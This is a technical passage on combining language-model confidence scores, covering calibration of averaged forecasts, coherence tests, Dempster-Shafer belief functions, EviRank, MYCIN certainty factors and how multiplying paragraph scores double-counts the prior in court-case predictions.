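| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 94% |
| 0.8 and 0.2, in either order | 32% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 6% |

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that this is unavoidable. If two or more calibrated forecasts of the same event sometimes differ, any average that gives weight to each of them is miscalibrated. A short calculation shows why. Let p and q be two calibrated scores, let m = wp + (1 − w)q be their weighted average, and let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If m were calibrated, the error Y − m would average zero at every value of m, so m(Y − m) would also average zero. But because p and q are calibrated, pY has the same mean as p², and qY has the same mean as q². Substituting these gives

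mean of m(Y − m) = w(1 − w) × mean of (p − q)².

The right side is positive unless p and q always agree. In the example, both sides equal 0.029. A positive value means that the average tends to be too low when it is high and too high when it is low, as in the table. The more two calibrated sources differ, the larger this error becomes. (The result does not apply to alternative cases such as the two Cambridges, where the mean is correct.)

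*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to forecasts of quantities such as temperature. It also points out that averaging makes forecasts less confident, which helps if the inputs were overconfident. If the two sources gave scores of 0.94 and 0.06 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, each would be overconfident, but their average would be perfectly calibrated. Calibrating scores before averaging them can therefore make the result worse. A developer can instead recalibrate the average, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did with Platt scaling.

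Bayesian updating gives the right answer in the example because the sources are independent and the prior is 0.5. If either condition changes, the right answer can be different, even if both scores are still 0.8 and both sources are still calibrated.

| Circumstances | Correct probability of X |
|---|---|
| Independent sources, prior of 0.5 | 0.94 |
| One source copies the other | 0.80 |
| Independent sources, prior of 0.9 | 0.64 |

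A record of each source's calibration does not show which row applies. In some cases the scores also leave out the important information. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, two people each see a different coin, and the claim is that the coins landed differently. Each person can only give a probability of 0.5, which is calibrated, although together they have seen enough to settle the question. Both scores are 0.5 whether or not the coins match, so no formula can recover the answer from them. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) uses an equivalent example to prove that, if nothing is known about how two forecasters' information is related, no rule for combining their forecasts has a better worst case than always answering 0.5.

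### Testing structure, faithfulness and usefulness

Matta and colleagues argue that calibration is too weak a standard for confidence scores. Their first example is a constant predictor, such as a perfectly calibrated model that always reports 0.6. If the model gives three rival answers to one question, their scores sum to 1.8.

In July 2026 they proposed three groups of tests. Structural tests check whether scores obey the axioms of probability. Faithfulness tests check whether scores stay the same when only the wording changes, and usefulness tests measure calibration and discrimination. Their main experiments used one model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, which answered each question 16 times at a temperature of 0.5.

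One structural test used two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" The easier version supplies the answer to the first step and asks only "Where was David Fincher born?" Anyone who can answer the full question by working through both steps can also answer the easier one, so the full question should not have the higher score. The stricter product rule requires the score for the full question to equal the score for the first step multiplied by the score for the second step given the first.

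| Test | Verbalized scores | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of rival answers' scores from a sum of 1 | 5.06 | 0 |
| Error in the product rule | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Full question scored above the easier step | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Change when the question is reworded | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.825 |

Verbalized scores look more coherent in the middle three rows only because nearly all of them were close to 1. If every score is 1, the product rule holds because 1 × 1 = 1, the full question never has a higher score than the easier step, and rewording changes nothing. A model can get these results without distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. The problem shows up in the first row, because if a model gives six different answers to one question and scores each of them 1, the scores sum to 6 instead of 1. Sampling agreement passes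 that test automatically, since the shares of the different answers always add up to 1. Its scores varied much more, so it could fail the other tests.

The 31% figure is evidence that sampling agreement is unsafe to treat as a probability, but it may overstate the incoherence. Suppose a model wrongly assigns a 0.9 probability that Ridley Scott directed *Fight Club*, and is sure where Scott was born. When asked where the film's director was born, its answer could score 0.9. If the prompt then names the actual director, David Fincher, the score could fall to 0.5 because the model is less sure where Fincher was born. These scores are coherent, since the two answers are about different directors. The test detects a contradiction only if the model's answer to the full question relies on the correct first step. The product-rule test has the same weakness.

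Chance could account for some of the reversals too. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time in the long run, that answer's share of 16 samples has a standard deviation of 0.11. Matta and colleagues argue that sampling noise did not cause the violations, because the violations grew when they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16. But that comparison measured the effect of rewording, not how often the full question outscored the easier step.

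A violation can also come from either the model or the readout. Sampling agreement matches a model's credence only under the sampling assumption, which may be false. Matta and colleagues propose attributing violations to the model if the readout passes the faithfulness tests but fails the structural ones. Sampling agreement failed one of the faithfulness tests, because rewording a question changed its scores by 0.163 on average. By their criterion, the 31% cannot be attributed to the model, although they describe it as a failure of the model.

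The results for other models are much less precise. Across five older models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the full question had the higher score in 14% to 40% of cases. The standard errors were 7 to 9 percentage points, which implies that each figure comes from about 40 questions or fewer.

None of the main experiment's readouts was well calibrated. The verbalized scores had a calibration error of about 0.78, which is what a model would get if it always wrote 1 and was right 22% of the time. The experiment therefore does not show that calibrated scores can break the axioms. That conclusion rests on the arguments about the constant predictor and the example with 0.3. The experiment does show that a better calibrated readout can do worse on some coherence tests.

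Changes to a model or its prompt had mixed effects. Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its product-rule error from 0.244 to 0.144, but rewording had nearly the same effect as before. The further training that turned Llama 3.1 70B into Nemotron increased the product-rule error by 15%.

### What a calibrated score permits

Calibration justifies acting on one score, for one kind of question, in cases like those in the test. Adding a second score can break the last condition because it narrows the group of cases. In the example with two independent sources, a score of 0.8 from one source is right 80% of the time overall, but 94% of the time when the other source agrees and 50% when it disagrees. The first score is therefore no longer calibrated within either of these narrower groups.

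Matta and colleagues show how much calibration depends on the test cases by considering only the questions a model gets wrong. Every score above 0 is too high for that group. This test is unfair, since even a forecaster who correctly gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would fail it if someone counted only the tails. A fairer test uses groups that a developer can identify in advance. Suppose answers with a score of 0.8 are right 95% of the time on history questions and 65% of the time on medical questions. The score is calibrated on an equal mix of the two subjects, but a hospital that relied on it would get wrong answers almost twice as often as it expected.

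Such differences occur in practice. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which covers over 100 languages, reports that LLaMA3 stayed calibrated only in English. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes a way to find groups of inputs on which a model is over- or underconfident when its overall figures do not show this. Developers can use multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within many groups at once. But it still requires test data that represent the area of use, as *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) acknowledges.

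The precision of a score also matters. If a readout gives every case a slightly different number, such as 0.6131 or 0.6134, each value occurs only once, so nobody can check how often it is right. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure of calibration can both protect every user who acts on the exact scores and be reliably estimated from a sample. They propose changing how people use the scores. If users round each score to a coarser value and act on that, a tester can check each rounded value against many outcomes.

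## Whether scores can be read as belief functions

Scores of 0.24 for a claim and 0.50 for its negation cannot both be probabilities, because they sum to 0.74 instead of 1. In Dempster-Shafer theory they can both be degrees of belief, with the remaining 0.26 committed to neither side. The theory has its own axioms, and we can check whether language models' scores obey them.

*Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (Shafer, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, explains belief functions with the example of a man named Fred. About 80% of the time, Fred truthfully reports what he knows. The rest of the time he speaks carelessly, and his remarks may be true or false. If Fred says the streets are slippery, his record supports a belief of 0.8 that they are. The remaining 0.2 does not support the opposite, because a careless remark can still be true, so the belief in "not slippery" is 0.

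A Bayesian would need two more numbers: the prior probability that the streets are slippery and the chance that a careless remark by Fred is true. Shafer argues that the belief-function argument is more convincing when there is no good evidence for these numbers. "Belief" here means the strength of the support for a claim, and nobody has to hold a credence of that size.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

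A mass function m divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possible answers, with no weight on the empty set. Weight on a set supports the claim that the answer is somewhere in that set, without favouring any member. Two quantities follow for any claim A:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A = 1 − Bel(not A).

Belief in A is the weight that supports A, and plausibility is the weight that does not contradict it. *InfoGatherer* (2026), a system that retrieves documents and questions the user, represents a patient's fever as absent, mild or severe. For example, the evidence might put 0.5 on "severe", 0.2 on "mild or severe" and 0.3 on the whole set, which expresses ignorance.

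| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.5 |
| Severe | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mild or severe | 0.7 | 1 |

If all the weight lies on single answers, belief and plausibility are equal and the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution.

### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines the mass functions of two independent sources. It multiplies each weight from one source by each weight from the other and assigns the product to the overlap of the two sets:

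m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − κ).

The conflict κ is the sum of the products for which B and C do not overlap. The rule discards these products and divides the rest by 1 − κ so that they sum to 1.

In Shafer's example, a thermometer that is 99% likely to be working shows a temperature at which ice could not have formed on the streets. This reading contradicts Fred's statement.

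| Fred | Thermometer | Product | What follows | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Working | 0.792 | Impossible | 0 |
| Truthful | Not working | 0.008 | Slippery | 0.04 |
| Careless | Working | 0.198 | Not slippery | 0.95 |
| Careless | Not working | 0.002 | Nothing | 0.01 |

The conflict is 0.792, so the combined beliefs are calculated from the remaining 0.208. Shafer also considers the case where Fred tends to speak carelessly when the thermometer is broken. Each source is as reliable overall as before, but the belief in "slippery" falls from 0.04 to 0.005. The sources' separate mass functions are therefore not enough to determine the combined one.

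### Tests for beliefs and plausibilities

Beliefs in mutually exclusive claims sum to at most 1, because a non-empty set can fit inside only one of the claims, and weight on a set that spans several counts towards none of them. Plausibilities of claims that together cover every possibility sum to at least 1, because every non-empty set overlaps at least one of them.

Disjunctions make stricter tests. If Y and Z are exclusive, all the weight that supports either of them also supports "Y or Z", so

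Bel(Y or Z) ≥ Bel(Y) + Bel(Z).

With three labels, the plausibilities of the three either/or statements must sum to at least 2, because even a set containing only one label overlaps two of those statements.

The averages used in these tests come from Li and colleagues' linked questions about texts with three possible labels. If the averages fail a test, some texts must fail it too, because a test that held for every text would also hold for the averages. Passing shows much less, because other texts can offset the ones that fail.

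| Test | Requirement | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs: claim and negation | At most 1 | 1.054, fails | 0.736, passes |
| Beliefs: three labels | At most 1 | 1.14, fails | 0.71, passes |
| Beliefs: "Y or Z" minus its two parts | At least 0 | −0.137, fails | −0.041, fails |
| Plausibilities: claim and negation | At least 1 | 1.054, passes | 0.736, fails |
| Plausibilities: three labels | At least 1 | 1.14, passes | 0.71, fails |
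| Plausibilities: three either/or statements | At least 2 | 1.87, fails | 1.31, fails |

Jev's scores for the three labels could be plausibilities but not beliefs, and its scores for disjunctions rule out plausibilities as well. If 0.624 is the average plausibility of "Y or Z", the average belief in the remaining label is 0.376. The beliefs in the three exclusive labels then sum to 1.13, which exceeds the maximum of 1. Jev's scores for "not X" are higher. To be plausibilities, they must sum to at least 2 across the three labels. Their sum is just above that overall, at 2.02, but only 1.91 on the medical texts.

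Qwen's first-token scores look more promising as beliefs because they leave an average of 0.26 committed to neither a claim nor its negation. However, the two labels in a disjunction average 0.238 each, so "Y or Z" should average at least 0.476, and it averages 0.435. The shortfall of 0.041 is small but statistically clear. It understates the failures because some disjunctions score well above the sum of their parts, which offsets the ones that fall short. If every disjunction that passes is counted as having zero shortfall, the figures that Li and colleagues report imply an average shortfall of 0.10.

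Some of this may come from the readout, because Qwen often put less probability on "yes" and "no" for these questions. The negated wording passes on average, at 0.498. But "not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same set of labels, so a belief function must give them the same value.

Individual answers also break the rule that a claim cannot score higher than another claim it implies. Beliefs, plausibilities and probabilities all follow this rule. For example, "neutral" implies "not contradiction", so "neutral" should not score higher than "not contradiction". Jev violated the rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen's first-token scores did so in 14.5%.

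Qwen's verbalized scores do no better. On the texts with a premise and a hypothesis, their averages imply a sum of 0.91 for the three labels, which is too low for plausibilities. The sum for a claim and its negation is 1.03, slightly too high for beliefs, though the excess may be due to chance.

Jev's averages fit the theory well if scores for single labels are read as plausibilities and scores for "Y or Z" as beliefs. The plausibility of X and the belief in "Y or Z" must sum to 1, and the averages sum to 1.004. But both questions begin "Is it true that the label is", and the wording gives no reason to take the first score as absence of contradiction and the second as support.

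These conclusions are inferences from a study designed to test the probability axioms. No published experiment appears to have tested language models' scores directly against the axioms for belief functions. Such an experiment would need to include disjunctions, because scores can easily pass tests that check only sums. A program that answers 1 to every question passes both sum tests for plausibilities, even though its answers express complete ignorance. Matta and colleagues' verbalized scores, nearly all close to 1, could be plausibilities in this sense, but then they would give almost no information about which answer is right.

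### How a score becomes a mass function

Even a score that passes every test does not determine a mass function by itself. If two independent sources each give a claim a score of 0.3, a developer still has to decide how to assign the remaining 0.7 of each source's mass.

| Meaning of 0.3 | Remaining 0.7 | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Counts against the claim | 0.155 | 0.155 |
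| Belief | Uncommitted | 0.51 | 1 |
| Plausibility | Counts against the claim, and the 0.3 is uncommitted | 0 | 0.09 |

In the first row, Dempster's rule gives the claim 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and its negation 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. It discards the conflicting 0.42, so the result is 0.09/0.58, or 0.155, which is also the Bayesian result with a prior of 0.5. In the second row, the rule leaves 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 uncommitted and assigns the remaining 0.51 to the claim. A system that accepts claims with a belief above 0.5 would accept this one, although both sources count against it under the other two readings.

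Token probabilities have the same ambiguity. A classifier usually produces its probabilities with a softmax, a formula that turns total scores for the possible answers into positive numbers that sum to 1. Denœux (2018) proves in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* that each input to a softmax can be treated as a separate piece of evidence. Dempster's rule then combines these pieces, and each output probability is the plausibility of that answer divided by the total plausibility of all the single answers. The last layer of a language model also uses a softmax, so a similar reading should be possible.

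However, Denœux's result does not make it possible to recover the masses from a probability. With two possible answers, a probability of 0.5 can mean that there is no evidence and all the mass is uncommitted, or that strong evidence points both ways, with a mass of 0.5 on each answer. The token probability is the same in both cases, although a system might reasonably look for more information in the first and investigate the contradiction in the second.

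Another method starts with counts of evidence. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) uses subjective logic, which is related to Dempster-Shafer theory. With r units of evidence for a claim and s against it, the belief is r/(r + s + 2), the disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). Three units for and one against give an uncertainty of 0.33, while thirty for and ten against give 0.05, although the ratio of supporting to opposing evidence is the same.

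Using the formula requires a reason for treating something as one unit of evidence. Suppose a developer counts each sampled answer as a unit, and 12 out of 16 agree. The uncertainty is 2/18, or 0.11. If the developer instead samples 160 answers and 120 agree, the uncertainty falls to 0.01, although the model has received no new information about the world.

### Belief as probability and belief as evidence

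Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, distinguish two things a belief function can represent. The first is a generalized probability, where a belief is a lower bound on a probability and a plausibility is an upper bound. Under this reading, the probability of a severe fever in the fever example is between 0.5 and 1. The second is a piece of evidence, which changes one probability distribution into another.

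Dempster's rule suits belief functions that represent evidence. In such a function, a belief of 0.3 with 0.7 uncommitted has the same effect as a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or 1.43. With a prior of 0.5, one piece of evidence of this strength raises the probability to 0.59, and a second independent piece raises it to 0.67.

Combining lower bounds this way makes no sense. If two experts each conclude that a claim has a probability of at least 0.3, their statements together still imply only that it is at least 0.3 and don't justify raising the bound to 0.51. According to *Two Views of Belief*, many of the known problems with belief functions come from confusing these two interpretations.

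A thought experiment in *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer In Evidential Reasoning* (Fung and Chong, 2013) shows how wrong the result can be. One sensor watches many throws of a die and reports that half were odd. Another watches different throws of the same die and reports that half were above three. If each report becomes a mass function with 0.5 on each half of the outcomes, Dempster's rule gives the number 2 a belief and a plausibility of exactly 0.25. But the reports allow any probability from 0 to 0.5 for a 2, including the one-sixth of a fair die. Fung and Chong attribute the error to the rule's independence condition, because the throws were separate but the uncertainty about the die was shared. Halpern and Fagin's distinction also applies, since the masses here describe frequencies.

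*Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) keeps belief functions but rejects Dempster's rule. One of its objections is that when two sources agree on a coin's bias, the rule can give a stronger bias than either source reported. If both put the probability of heads at 0.8, the rule gives 0.94. Ordinary probability theory has no general rule for merging two distributions over the same outcomes either.

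Generalized probabilities need a different rule for updating on new facts. *A new approach to updating beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern, 2013) illustrates this with a puzzle about three prisoners. One, chosen at random, will be pardoned, and the other two will be executed. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other prisoners who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully names the second.

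If the third prisoner has the pardon, the jailer had to name the second. If the first prisoner has it, the jailer could have named either of the others, and would have named the second with some probability α. The first prisoner's chance of a pardon is then α/(1 + α), which is between 0 and 1/2. Fagin and Halpern's method gives this whole range. The method derived from Dempster's rule gives 1/2, which is right only if α = 1, meaning that the jailer names the second prisoner whenever possible.

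Most confidence scores for language models resemble the experts' conclusions more than Fred's testimony. A prompt that asks how likely a claim is, given everything in a document, calls for an overall judgment. Two wordings of that prompt produce two judgments of the same document, so it would be wrong to treat the scores as masses from independent pieces of evidence, even if each score were a valid belief.

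A developer could build a mass function from a model's record, as Shafer does for Fred, but the mass on an answer should be based on how often the model answers from knowledge, not how often it is right. Suppose a source answers yes/no questions from knowledge 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, with half the guesses correct. It will be right 90% of the time, but a calibrated score of 0.9 would justify a belief of only 0.8. Working out that belief from the score requires the rate of lucky guesses, which is one of the numbers Shafer hoped to avoid needing.

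### How EviRank builds its masses

Developers already use Dempster-Shafer methods with language models. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) lists systems that use them to resolve conflicts between retrieved documents or merge the verdicts of several model judges, and also uses the theory to combine evidence from models in a debate. In *EviRank*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the theory to estimate confidence in each position of a ranked list of recommendations. They tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on film, grocery and game recommendations. Each list had 20 candidates, including the item that the user chose next.

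EviRank takes three measurements from a single run of the model. The first is how much closer an item is to the user's past choices than the next item in the list, based on the model's internal representations. The second is how narrowly the model's attention focuses on parts of the input. The third is the difference between the highest token probabilities at two neighbouring positions.

Each measurement e becomes a belief mass by a formula from subjective logic. For a list of M positions, the mass on position p and the uncommitted mass are

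bₚ = eₚ / S and o = M / S, where S = e₁ + … + e_M + M.

The masses sum to 1 by construction. But the formula treats e as a number of units of evidence, and there is no obvious reason to count a difference of 0.2 in token probability as a fifth of a unit. The choice of unit determines how much mass is left uncommitted, which represents ignorance. If the attention measurement is 0.5 at all 20 positions, the uncommitted mass is 20/30, or 0.67. Multiplying every measurement by 10 would reduce it to 20/120, or 0.17. The attention and probability measurements cannot exceed 1, so with 20 candidates their uncommitted masses cannot fall below 0.5, however strongly the model favors one candidate.

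It is also unclear what claim the masses support. A mass function over positions treats them as exclusive possibilities, which would make sense if the masses were about where the user's next choice appears in the list. But focused attention at position 15 might show that the model had a clear reason to put an item there, which is hardly evidence that the user will choose that item over the first. If the masses instead express confidence that each position is correctly filled, the possibilities are not exclusive, since all 20 positions can be correct at once.

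Yan and colleagues describe the three sets of masses as independent, but all three come from the same run of the same model. *GSAR* (2026), a system for checking claims made by groups of models, avoids the full version of Dempster's rule because the outputs of tools used in one investigation are not independent. Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* proposes a rule for cases where independence is doubtful. The rule considers other ways the sources could be related, keeps those with the least conflict and selects the result that commits to the least. For two beliefs of 0.3 in the same claim, it gives 0.3, as if one source had copied the other, instead of the 0.51 that Dempster's rule gives.

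EviRank modifies Dempster's rule to give less weight to sources with a large uncommitted mass, but the published formula does not always produce a mass function. Take two sources that each put 0.5 on the first of two positions and leave 0.5 uncommitted. The formula gives the first position 0.3125 and leaves 0.5625 uncommitted, for a total of 0.875. The total would be 1 if the formula reduced each source's belief and added the removed weight to that source's uncommitted mass before combining the sources. The printed formula makes this adjustment in only some of its terms.

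The remaining justification for EviRank is that it works better than the alternatives, and the evidence for that is modest. Yan and colleagues measured whether lists with higher confidence were better ranked, using a rank correlation that is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. For the top five films with Qwen2.5, the correlation was 0.158 for the full system, 0.153 with the standard Dempster's rule and 0.151 with the attention measurement alone.

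Reordering the model's lists with the masses raised the share of users whose next film was in the top five from 50.4% to 52.7%. A further step, with parameters fitted to known choices, raised it to 57.0%. Yan and colleagues say that the resulting scores are not calibrated probabilities and should be read as indicating how reliable each position is. Reordering requires only that higher scores go with better rankings, so the improvement is not evidence that the masses measure support or ignorance.

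## What happens when scores are multiplied as evidence

Bayesian updating and Dempster's rule both multiply the numbers they combine, so they can turn many scores that each weakly favor a claim into near certainty. That is the right result if each number measures the strength of a separate piece of evidence. For Bayesian updating, the numbers must be likelihood ratios and the pieces of evidence must be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one piece doesn't help us predict the others. Two witnesses who watched an accident from different windows can meet this condition even though they usually agree, because their agreement comes only from seeing the same accident. If they talked before giving their statements, they may also share mistakes, and the condition fails.

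### The prior inside a score

A prompt that asks how likely a claim is, given a passage, requests a posterior probability, the probability after taking the evidence into account. Its odds are the prior odds O multiplied by the passage's likelihood ratio L. If a system multiplies the odds of k such scores, it gets

Oᵏ × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₖ,

but the correct posterior odds include O only once.

The extra copies of the prior can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.25, and three independent passages each have a likelihood ratio of 2 in its favour. Each passage alone raises the probability to 0.33, and together they raise it to 0.67. Converting the three scores of 0.33 to odds and multiplying them gives odds of 0.125, or a probability of 0.11, which is lower than the prior even though every passage supports the claim.

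A system can divide out the extra copies of the prior, but only if it knows which prior the model used. Prompts often don't specify one, and a model may not use its own prior consistently. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a model that had a strong prior belief in a hypothesis but gave it a probability of only 0.51 once the prompt included experimental evidence. An explicit Bayesian update gave 0.74. The score of 0.51 apparently contained hardly any of the prior, so dividing by that prior would have been a mistake.

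Another option is to ask separately for the two probabilities that make up a likelihood ratio. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy in language models, collects both, as well as the posterior.

A small error in a score near zero can ruin this method. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and they estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. In 99% to 100% of trials, they answered exactly 0% for nurses, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. The models' stated posteriors also depended on the order of the questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always gave 1.00 when it estimated the percentages first, but its median answer was 0.95 when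 it estimated them last.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, avoided zeros by using ratings. Gemini 3 Flash read the results of each web search and rated from 0 to 10 how typical they would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. A program added 0.5 to both ratings and divided one by the other, so the ratio always lay between 1/21 and 21. The table compares the Brier scores of three methods on 80 forecasting questions. The scores are converted from the index that Murphy reports, and lower scores are better.

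| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.136 |
| Best version with multiplied ratios | 0.117 |
| Model revises its own probability after each search | 0.088 |

The multiplied ratios did worse than the model's own revisions, even after Murphy discounted them heavily by raising each one to a power. The best power for each version was between 0 and 0.35. At 0.35, a ratio of 9 counts as only 2.2, and at 0 it has no effect. Murphy chose the powers on the same 80 questions, which favours the multiplied versions. Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio worked even worse, because its answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

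Models do much better when someone has already specified the probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated on evidence in a prompt, but that reasoning and the ability to run code improved their results drastically. In one task, models classified invented proteins from the results of invented experiments, and the experimenters had set every probability, whereas a court case or a news report has no such numbers.

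Wu (2026) recommends in *Split the Labor* that developers estimate likelihood ratios from past outcomes instead of using stated confidence. A model reads each source separately, and the system sorts the readings by observable features, such as the source's length and whether the model gave a reason grounded in the source. Past cases then show how often each kind of reading supports true and false conclusions.

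This method also gives a likelihood ratio to a source that does not support the conclusion. In Wu's example, a reading supports a true conclusion 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and the prior is 0.2. If two of three sources support the conclusion, its probability is 0.39. If two of six do, it is about 0.001, because at least one of the other four would very probably have supported a true conclusion. The example assumes the readings are independent. Wu derived the rule mathematically but did not deploy it.

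### MYCIN's certainty factors

The same problem arose in medical software in the 1970s. MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, used rules to infer from findings which bacteria were infecting a patient. Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1 that specified how much a finding should lower or raise belief in a hypothesis.

MYCIN's creators, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, defined a positive certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that a finding removes, and a negative one as the share of the existing belief that it removes. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013, dating from 1985) shows that under this definition the result depends on the order of the findings. With a prior of 0.4 and two findings with factors of 0.7 and −0.5, applying the positive finding first raises the probability to 0.82, and the negative one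 then lowers it to 0.41. In the reverse order, the probability falls to 0.20 and then rises to 0.76.

In practice, MYCIN combined certainty factors with separate formulas that gave the same result in any order, such as x + y − xy for two positive factors. Heckerman showed that formulas of this kind amount to multiplying likelihood ratios, provided that the evidence is conditionally independent. On one suitable scale, a likelihood ratio of L becomes a certainty factor of (L − 1)/(L + 1), so a ratio of 4 becomes 0.6. Multiplying the ratios for two such findings gives 16, or a factor of 0.88, which is close to the 0.84 given by MYCIN's formula.

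The experts' numbers came from inconsistent questions. Interviewers asked some experts how strongly they believed in a hypothesis given a finding, which is a posterior probability, and asked others how strongly the finding confirmed the hypothesis, which is a change in belief. Heckerman suggested asking how common the finding is when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Alternatively, experts could imagine that the hypothesis had a probability of 1/2 before the finding and estimate its probability afterward. A prompt to a language model could use either of these methods, but with the second, developers would have to check whether the model actually started from 1/2.

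Leaving out the prior is equivalent to assuming that the claim is as likely to be true as false. This follows from a result in *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (Grosof, 2013), a companion to Heckerman's paper, which shows that three methods are the same calculation on different scales: combining revised certainty factors, multiplying likelihood ratios, and using Dempster's rule with no uncommitted mass.

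### Paragraph scores in court cases

Saka tested multiplication on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each scored 200 cases, and the court had found a violation in half of them. For each case, the models gave an overall probability of a violation and a separate score for every paragraph of facts. The combined system processed the paragraph scores with Bayesian updating, Dempster's rule and belief propagation, a method that here discounts overlapping evidence.

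| | AUROC, Opus 4.8 | AUROC, GPT-5.5 | Calibration error, Opus 4.8 | Calibration error, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's overall probability | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| Mean of paragraph scores | (not given) | (not given) | 0.160 | 0.125 |
| Combined system | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.457 | 0.463 |

The combined system did not rank cases better than the models' overall probabilities. Its AUROC was lower for both models, though with 200 cases the uncertainty ranges overlap. Calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8 and more than doubled for GPT-5.5. Averaging the same paragraph scores kept the error at 0.16 or below, so the increase came from how the system combined them.

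Saka also tried a logistic regression as the reader, in place of a language model. It was trained on 9,000 other cases and scored each paragraph by the words in it. In the combined system, its scores did about as well as the language models', with an AUROC of 0.831.

### Nine paragraphs and two priors

The nine paragraph scores that average 0.79 but combine into 0.12 come from the case of an elderly man who had a child with a married woman. The national courts rejected his paternity claim because he filed it too late, without considering his reasons for the delay or the child's interests. The European Court found a violation. The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's score for each paragraph and the probability of a violation after each one, starting from Saka's prior of 0.898 and from an even prior.

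| Paragraph | Score | Likelihood ratio, prior 0.898 | Probability so far | Likelihood ratio, prior 0.5 | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.560 | 1.27 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.252 | 2.33 | 0.748 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.140 | 4.26 | 0.927 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.041 | 2.33 | 0.967 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 0.047 | 10.1 | 0.997 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.008 | 1.38 | 0.998 |
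| 7 | 0.97 | 3.67 | 0.028 | 32.3 | 0.9999 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 3.67 | 0.095 | 32.3 | 0.999998 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 1.31 | 0.121 | 11.5 | 0.9999998 |

Changing only the prior moves the result from 0.12 to almost exactly 1.

Raising the prior in this calculation lowers the result. The nine scores combine to 0.82 with a prior of 0.85, but to 0.10 with a prior of 0.90. The formula multiplies by the prior odds once, as the starting point, and divides by them nine times, once in each likelihood ratio, so it divides by them eight times on net. This division would be correct only if each score already contained a prior of 0.898.

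The even prior gives the right verdict but with unjustified certainty. Paragraphs 7 to 9 all describe how the national courts refused to weigh the human side of the case. Together they multiply the odds by about 12,000, although they largely make the same point.

### Which way the prior pulls

Saka attributes the high calibration error to a mismatch of priors. About 90% of the training cases had violations, compared with half of the test sample, and Saka concludes that the formula pushed probabilities towards the majority outcome. The mismatch is real, but in cases with several paragraphs the high prior lowers the probability of a violation. Suppose every paragraph scores 0.80 and the prior is 0.898. The formula gives a probability of 0.80 for one paragraph, 0.15 for five, and about 0.00000002 for 25. Saka's cases had 20 to 25 paragraphs on average.

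Saka's figures also suggest this. Elsewhere in the study, undamped multiplication drove 96% of cases to a probability of 0.000, which means no violation, the less common outcome. The calibration error alone can't show whether multiplication pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1. If half the cases are violations, a program that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1 both have a calibration error of 0.5.

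Correcting the prior is not enough to fix the system while it treats 25 overlapping paragraphs as independent. Replacing 0.898 with 0.5, the actual share of violations in the sample, would raise the results. If most paragraphs score above 0.5, as they did in the example, many cases would then end up near 1, and calibration could be just as bad.

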